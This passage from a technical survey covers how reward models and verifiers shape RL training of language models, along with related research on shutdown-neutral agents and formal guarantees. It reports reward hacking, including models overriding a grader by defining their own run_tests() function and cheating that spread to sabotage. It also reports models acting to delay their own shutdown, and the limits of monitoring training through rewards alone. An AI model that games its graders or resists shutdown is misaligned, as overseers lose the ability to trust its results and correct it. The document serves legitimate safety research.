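| Starting policy | 0.30 | 0.31 | 94% |
| β = 1/6 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 27% |
| β = 1/20 | 0.92 | 0.40 | under 0.1% |

The proxy correctly ranks a, b and c, which make up 96% of the starting policy's outputs. Its errors all involve d and e, which become common only after optimisation. A designer who measured 94% accuracy before training would have no warning of the fall. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that comparing average scores on a test set also misses errors among the highest-scoring responses.

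### Reward variance

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be hard to learn from. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but policy-gradient methods such as GRPO also use the size of the difference.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance. For a given prompt, it is the average squared difference between a response's score and the mean score, over responses drawn from the policy. Let V be the average reward variance across the training prompts under the starting policy. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

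C·V^(−1/3),

where C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the length of the responses and the network, but not on the reward model's accuracy. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. The proof shows that when the scores of likely responses are nearly equal, the gradient is small and cannot grow quickly. An all-fail group in GRPO is the extreme case, with a variance of zero.

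For example, suppose a policy gives a good response with probability p and a bad one otherwise, and the reward model scores the good one higher by δ. Its accuracy is 100% for any positive δ. The reward variance is p(1 − p)δ². If each response has its own adjustable parameter and there is no KL penalty, p grows at the rate

2δ·p²(1 − p)².

Going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9 then takes 6.6/δ units of training time.

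| Score gap δ | Accuracy | Starting variance | Time to reach p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.25 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.000025 | 664 |

The second reward model takes 100 times as long. The theorem guarantees a slowdown of only about 22 times, so low variance can slow training more than the bound suggests. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the policy would never reach the target, because the penalised optimum for δ = 0.01 is p = 0.525.

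Multiplying every score by 100 would fix this example, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. But a common scale does not solve the problem when there are more kinds of response. Suppose a response can be wrong, passable or excellent, and two reward models both score responses from 0 to 1.

| | Wrong | Passable | Excellent | Variance for a beginner | Variance for an expert |
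|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2025 | 0.0025 |
| Second reward model | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.2025 |

Here the beginner gives wrong and passable responses equally often, and the expert gives passable and excellent ones equally often. Both reward models are perfectly accurate, but the beginner learns faster from the first and the expert from the second. A leaderboard that gives each reward model a single score can't show this. Razin and colleagues proved a general version of the result, in which training with each of two reward models can be arbitrarily slower than training with the other, depending on the starting policy.

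One experiment tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several reward models, with a separate, high-quality reward model standing in for the true reward. One proxy was the true reward with the gaps between scores shrunk and the ranking unchanged, so it had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on a proxy with 66% accuracy on the policy's own outputs and a variance of 0.630. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, whose variance was 0.256.

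After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one built to demonstrate the effect, so the negative correlation doesn't mean accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

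In a second experiment, several language models were trained on four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. Training on the reward model with the highest variance always raised its score the most, because high variance speeds up learning whether or not the scores are right. But that reward model was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

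A designer can estimate the variance before training, without human labels, by scoring a few dozen responses to each of a sample of prompts.

### How well accuracy predicts training

Accuracy is a good guide when the reward model only selects responses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. No training takes place, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick from 16 responses, and found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and performance on a range of tasks.

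Malik and colleagues also trained policies on 17 reward models with PPO, another policy-gradient method. Reward models with low accuracy gave worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of training. They reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any later decline and may partly explain why the results were so similar.

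In other studies, how well accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance ranges from fairly well to almost not at all. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by reversing different shares of their training labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Testing more responses per prompt improved the prediction, even with the same labelling budget.

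Test scores have best predicted a reward model's over-optimisation in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 ways of building a test set. One design, taken from the original RewardBench, paired a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one from a language model. Its scores explained 3% of the variation in over-optimisation between reward models. A design with three correct and three incorrect solutions, drawn from many language models, explained 94%.

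One problem with the first design was the difference in length between solutions. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words) and machine-written ones averaged 407, so a reward model's bias toward long or short answers could affect its score. In the better designs, the solutions differed mainly in whether they were correct.

The best design explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results, a correlation of about 0.91. A different design best predicted over-optimisation. Picking the best of 16 designs after seeing the results makes the 83% figure somewhat optimistic, so it needs confirming on new reward models.

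Prediction was much worse for general chat. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models on 13 reward models each. Every accuracy measure they tried had a rank correlation below 0.4 with the gain in true reward, and some correlations were negative.

In theory, an error in a reward model matters little if the response already scores below the policy's average, because training makes that response less likely anyway. An error on a very rare response also has little effect at first, though this guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues. Some errors even help. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre response was much more common at the start, training on the true reward made the policy settle on it for a long time. Training on a proxy that wrongly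 scored it −1 led the policy straight to the best response.

Partial credit can cause the same delay. Shang and colleagues asked a small model to satisfy two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each rule could teach the model only the easier one. Rewarding only complete success could teach both, provided that some of the model's first attempts satisfied both rules.

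They used these ideas to design a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking when all the worse responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted better than ordinary accuracy, but it was one of the versions that stayed below 0.4.

The studies probably differ partly because they tested different ranges of reward models. Wen and colleagues deliberately included bad ones, which are easy to detect from their accuracy. When all the reward models are fairly accurate, other faults determine which one trains the best policy. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores by encouraging longer responses, whereas response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. A higher RewardBench score did not necessarily mean a better policy.

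### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily both times. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding and general tasks, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

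Lai and colleagues traced the difference to the judges' reasoning. In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has a bulleted list. A policy trained with that judge could earn reward by adding bullet points. To measure how common such faulty reasoning is, they had Gemini 3 Pro write reference explanations and check whether each judge's reasoning matched them.

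| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct choices with wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Correct choices with wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

A fidelity score counts a choice as correct only if the reasoning also matches. Across seven judges, ordinary accuracy correlated with the trained policies' performance at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while fidelity correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

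The contrast between accuracy and fidelity depends heavily on RRM-32B. Correlations calculated from the published results for the other six judges range from 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and from 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity is still ahead, but with six judges the difference could easily be due to chance. The RRM-32B case itself is stronger evidence, because accuracy did not reveal the kind of failure that a check needs to detect.

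Checking the reasons requires reference explanations, and two sound explanations of the same choice can differ. It also works only for judges that write explanations. Most reward models output just a number, so a designer can only compare scores with and without a suspect feature, as in the goblin example.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers often rely on a KL penalty to limit the damage from a reward model's errors. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

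Suppose a new policy gives responses with an error above t in a fraction 10/t of cases and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average score by roughly 10 or more, all of it from error. The table shows the KL divergence if the original chance of such an error was 1/t² (heavy-tailed) or e^(−t) (light-tailed).

| t | Share of responses changed | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
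| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the policy always needs a KL divergence of about 10 to gain the extra score. With the heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero as the errors get rarer and larger, so no fixed penalty weight is enough. Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic Goodhart", where the proxy return can grow without limit while the true return is no better than the starting policy's.

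More hopefully, they also proved that relaxing the penalty raises the true return without limit if the errors and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit. They acknowledge that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

A penalty on the χ² divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues used for policies that take many steps, works better in this example. The divergence is about 100 in both heavy-tailed cases, so the penalty does not vanish. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved that a family of related penalties limits the gain in proxy reward for many heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as 1/t². Limiting the proxy's gain does not ensure that the true reward rises. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for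 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that the KL penalty restricts how far the policy can move but leaves the proxy's errors in place. It adds that some recent large training runs use no KL penalty.

A designer can look for heavy tails before training by scoring many responses and plotting the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues did this for two reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and, for one of them, 16,000 responses from a language model. The scores looked light-tailed overall, although one plot for random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.

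A heavy tail in the scores would be a good reason not to rely on a KL penalty, although the theorem shows only that bad policies exist, not that training would find them. A light tail is weaker evidence of safety, because any reward with an upper limit avoids this failure but can still be badly wrong. A sample of 16,000 responses would also have about a 98% chance of missing the one-in-a-million worthless response in the earlier example.

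## What a proof about the reward says about the trained model

Most theorems about a reward describe either its optimal policy or every policy. Training produces a single policy, which depends not only on the reward but also on the starting model, the order of the prompts, the learning rate and chance. The same theorems can therefore hold in two training runs that end with very different behaviour.

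### One loophole, many outcomes

*Steering RL Training* describes a coding environment with a loophole. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model writes its own function with that name, the grader runs the model's version. Before training, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, tried this in 0.09% of its answers. Each training step used 256 answers, so an attempt would be expected about once every four steps. The exploit still became dominant in every observed run within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models used it 79% of the time in evaluation.

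EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports the opposite difficulty. Its roughly 750 coding problems contained 26 kinds of exploit, but Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use them very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. One reason may be that an exploit that works on one grader often fails on another.

The choice of model mattered too. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35%. When the prompt didn't, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

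Even repeating a run with a different random seed can change the result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In one, training against an AI judge collapsed in 5 of 10 repeats, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers that the judge accepted.

Deng and colleagues measured how much the training recipe matters. They did 325 runs, most of them with the run_tests() loophole, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers used the exploit. A policy that hacked more often before training could reach onset later than one that hacked less.

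Even with the same starting policy, the training recipe affected when exploitation began. Sampling more answers per prompt could make it start earlier, because a rare exploit is then more likely to appear and earn a reward. Putting easy problems first also tended to make it start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few honest answers succeed and compete with the exploit.

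### Simulating a run before training

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict the onset. For each prompt it stores the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct answer, an exploit, or anything else. A simulated training step then works as follows:

1. Choose the prompts that the recipe would use at this step.
2. Draw random outcomes for each prompt from its three probabilities.
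3. Compare each outcome's reward with the average for its prompt, as GRPO does.
4. Update the probabilities for every prompt, including those outside the batch.

The fourth step uses learned estimates of how strongly a behaviour rewarded on one prompt spreads to other prompts. Deng and colleagues fitted these estimates to 10 real runs of the smaller model, then simulated eight new recipes for the larger model 100 times each. They also trained the larger model 10 times on each recipe. As a benchmark, they used five of each recipe's real runs to predict the other five.

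| | Simulator | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The simulator can be more accurate than real runs because the onset varies so much between repeats that the median of five runs is noisy. Both averages include a recipe with a low learning rate on which both methods had zero error, probably because no run reached onset and the analysis recorded the last step instead. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

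Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to design and select four prompt orders. These delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders, and accuracy before onset was slightly higher.

This is good evidence that the timing of a known exploit is predictable. But SimHack needs reference runs on the same pool of prompts and software that recognises the exploit, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has seen. The reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. Estimating the starting probabilities took about a million more answers, 1,024 for each of 992 prompts. All eight test recipes also had the same loophole and used models from the same family.

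### Why some accepted errors spread

SimHack learns from data how an exploit spreads. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive conditions for this spread mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They study gradient flow, an idealised form of training that continuously moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises the verifier's reward fastest. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

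Let p be the share of answers that pass and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. The share of answers that are correct is then p(1 − q). It falls whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of passing answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers pass. When the left side is larger, the proxy return rises while the true return falls, which is reward hacking in the strict sense.

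To find when q grows, Moya and colleagues compare three directions in the space of parameters. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Then q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·|s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term is positive if a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and, for fixed gradients, increases with q, so errors can reinforce their own growth.

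In the simplest case, there is one prompt with three possible answers, each with its own adjustable parameter. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so errors become a larger share of the passing answers when they already make up more than half of them. The leap-year model started with 10% correct programs and 60% wrong programs that pass. Raising both in proportion left 14% correct, but under gradient flow the wrong program gains more because the model produces it more often. By the time 99% of answers pass, only about 3% are correct. If the starting 10% and 60% were swapped, the wrong program would fall to about 3% instead.

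Moya and colleagues saw the same dependence on the starting mixture in small simulations. When 10% of passing answers were wrong at the start, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right but whose earlier digits were wrong. After training, 99.4% of test answers passed and 2.2% were correct.

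In Zhang's runs on leaky test suites, by contrast, accepted errors did not spread. The formula may explain why, since the direction s_H is an average over all accepted errors. If every error uses the same trick, such as copying the hint, the individual directions largely agree and the average is long. If 250 problems each have their own error, and the errors' directions are unrelated but equal in length, the squared length of the average is only 1/250 of what it would be if the directions were identical. Zhang's errors were specific to their problems, which fits this explanation, but Moya and colleagues did not analyse Zhang's runs.

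The errors that Egashira and colleagues planted also fit this account. Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier passed any answer containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When it passed any answer opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did little harm. The damage rose with the trigger's starting frequency multiplied by its reward advantage over other answers. A designer who knows the trigger can measure both before training.

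Gupta and Joshi conclude that harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. The evidence supports this, but their conclusion helps predict harm only if someone can judge which errors are reproducible before seeing the result.

Such theories also fit some models better than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B kept learning with 40% of the rewards reversed, as the theory in *Rate or Fate?* predicts, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

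### What the verifier's feedback cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that the verifier's feedback alone can't reveal accepted errors, however closely a developer watches the training run.

The proof compares a case where every passing answer is correct with one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, and training uses only those rewards, so the prompts, answers, rewards and parameter updates have the same distribution. A monitor that uses only this record, with no other information about correctness, therefore raises an alarm equally often whether or not there are errors. The absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so presenting it as assurance would be misleading.

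Knowing that some errors exist doesn't solve the problem. For any answer that passes, the record is consistent with the monitor labeling that answer wrongly at least half the time. No automatic correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer errors without also reducing correct answers, because the record would fit equally well if the errors and the correct answers were swapped.

The result is general because it assumes no knowledge of the task. Anyone who knows the rule for century years can read the leap-year program and see that it is wrong, but that knowledge does not come from the verifier. The proof therefore rules out relying on reward curves alone, but leaves open checks by a person or a second model that reads the answers and understands the task.

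A small amount of outside information can help a lot. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked passing answers and used the labels to push the model away from errors while trying not to slow the rise in the pass rate. The final model was correct 97.2% of the time when they checked every passing answer, and 95.2% when they checked a quarter. Their guarantee requires the checks to cover all the errors the model can make, but partial checking may have worked well here because most of the errors came from copying the hint.

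### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

A model can also go wrong when the verifier makes no mistakes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a game in which an agent earns a reward if and only if it collects a coin. In training, the coin was always close to the end of the level. The agent learned to go to the end, and it kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. This is goal misgeneralisation, since the agent was still capable but pursued the wrong goal.

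We can easily prove that collecting the coin is optimal under this reward. But on the training levels, going to the end also collects the coin, so both policies have the same return. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and gives a second example. A model trained on correct labels for computer code could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code that would fool the engineer.

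Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere may not be enough. Suppose the coin is elsewhere in 1 training level out of 1,000 and is worth 1. An agent that always goes to the end has an average return of 0.999, so training that stops within 0.001 of the optimum can produce it. Its regret on the unusual level is 1, the largest possible, so minimising the worst regret on any level would rule it out. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising average return can produce goal misgeneralisation, while minimising the worst expected regret cannot. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find the policy the theorem describes.

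The theorem helps only if some training levels separate the two goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tries to predict an agent's behaviour from its whole training process. It covers over 100 training processes and tests the agents from each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

The wording of the training prompt can also change what a model learns from a reward. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in coding environments where cheating was possible. Models that learned to cheat also became more likely to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely did not follow.

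*Steering RL Training* tested whether such a prompt also prevents the cheating itself. The researchers encouraged the exploit with a prompt during training, then removed the prompt for the test. The protection was modest and varied a lot between runs, and coding performance fell somewhat. Inoculation prompting therefore looks more promising for limiting the consequences of cheating than for preventing it.

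### Gains from a random reward

A reward that is random and independent of the answer gives every policy the same expected return, but a model trained on it may still improve. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training on correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

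Shao and colleagues' explanation involves clipping, a rule that limits how far training can change each token's probability in one round. The limit is typically 20% in either direction, so a token with a probability of 0.5 can move freely between 0.4 and 0.6. Training ignores updates that would raise the probability further once it is above 0.6, or lower it further once it is below 0.4. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the range is 0.72 to 1.08. A probability can't exceed 1, so this token can fall below its range but never rise above it, and clipping can only push its probability up. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for this model included solving problems by writing code.

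*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that training was bringing out memorised answers. The Qwen model could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems that the model can't have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that stronger models can benefit from random rewards even outside the Qwen family. It also cites experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help.

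A random reward produced about three quarters of the gain from a correct one. The cause is still in dispute, but the result means that a higher benchmark score after training can be poor evidence that the reward was good. A developer can check this by training a second model on random rewards and comparing the two models' scores.

### A theorem tested in trained agents

Thornley and colleagues have tested a theorem about a reward in several kinds of trained agent. They want an agent that has no preference about how long it runs and therefore doesn't resist shutdown. Thornley, Roman and colleagues designed a reward for this, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024).

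The agent repeats the same task many times and can't tell the attempts apart. On attempt i, DReST multiplies the ordinary reward by

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k),

where λ is between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier attempts of the same length, and k is the number of possible lengths. It also divides the reward by the most that the agent could have earned in a run of that length. Choosing the same length repeatedly therefore earns less and less.

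Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always earns the most it can. Over 64 attempts, always choosing the same length earns about 19 in total, while choosing by a fair coin flip each time earns about 67 in total on average. The agent can't plan to alternate because every attempt looks the same to it.

Thornley and colleagues proved that every optimal policy under DReST is fully neutral and fully useful. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses between lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each with equal probability and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the fraction of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

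The first tests used grid worlds in which agents collect coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks and language models and tested them on new tasks. The table includes figures from a later account of that work. The baseline is an agent trained on an ordinary reward or, for the language models, the model before DReST training.

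| Agent | Neutrality: comparison | Neutrality: DReST | Usefulness: comparison | Usefulness: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, training grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Neural network (PPO), new grids | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, new prompts | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new prompts | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The theorem predicted the change in neutrality well, even though it doesn't cover new tasks. It did not predict that the neural networks would be more useful than ordinary agents on new grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random reduced overfitting. The result also depends on the training method. Standard methods that estimate the value of each action and pick the best can't learn the coin flip the theorem requires, so Thornley and colleagues used methods that directly adjust the probability of each action.

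Showing that an agent won't resist shutdown requires a further step. Thornley has argued that an agent with no preference between lengths, if it meets some other conditions, will never give anything up to change when it shuts down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* later tested this with prompts about uncertain shutdown times. In one, a model writing a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but this lowers the scores to 3 and 8. The change raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximises its expected score would make it. A neutral agent would refuse, because the change lowers the score for both shutdown times.

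Before DReST training, Qwen made such a change with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with 0.42. Training lowered these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. This is a substantial effect in a situation unlike the training prompts, but the theory predicts zero for a fully neutral agent. The trained Llama model also tended not to change the shutdown time when doing so carried no penalty or improved its score, so part of its result may reflect a general tendency to leave the shutdown time unchanged.

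Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions of this kind greatly reduce performance, but leaves open whether the loss is worth accepting. The usefulness measure can miss this loss. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run a coin worth 4, an agent that chooses each run with equal probability collects 3 on average instead of 4, but still has a usefulness of 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the everyday meaning of "useful". They reply that neutral agents can still pursue goals effectively in realistic settings, where the length of a run is uncertain, and plan to test this.

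### How much can formal guarantees promise?

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues against predicting a trained agent's goals from its reward function. Turner's reason is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so an agent does not automatically come to want reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it throws away rubbish. This training strengthens the robot's thoughts about rubbish. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no particular reason to seize it, because training never rewarded thoughts about pressing it.

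In a reply to the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything. But he expected that a system that understands its situation well would get more reward by choosing actions because they lead to reward than by trying to do the task, so training would tend to select that strategy over time. Turner answers that training can strengthen only what the agent tries, and an agent that already cares about rubbish may avoid trying the button.

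There is some evidence for each of them. The agent that ran past the coin had learned a goal that merely coincided with the reward. The models that wrote their own run_tests() function learned to interfere with the grader after a few attempts were rewarded. They still did this in tests where the grading function had a different name, so they had not just memorized a fixed phrase. But they may have learned a habit of overriding graders without wanting reward.

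Turner's objection applies to theorems about optimal policies, including his own theorem about keeping options open, but not to proofs that cover every policy, such as a proof that the finish is unreachable.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes guarantees about the AI system itself. Each guarantee combines a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that model. The case for this approach is that tests cover only the situations someone thought to try, and a capable system may behave differently when it recognises a test.

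Andrew Dickson argued in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to mathematical models, while the dangers are in the physical world. For example, nobody can model the human body accurately enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. Supporters of formal verification answer that the model can be conservative instead of exact, and that the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Engineers already make safety arguments of this kind for aircraft.

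This answer is more convincing for short tasks in controlled surroundings than for an agent acting freely in the world. In the worst case described earlier, with γ = 0.99, a 1% error in the transition probabilities can reverse almost any comparison between policies. A cautious model would have to allow for errors of that size, and might then rule out most useful behaviour as well as harmful behaviour.
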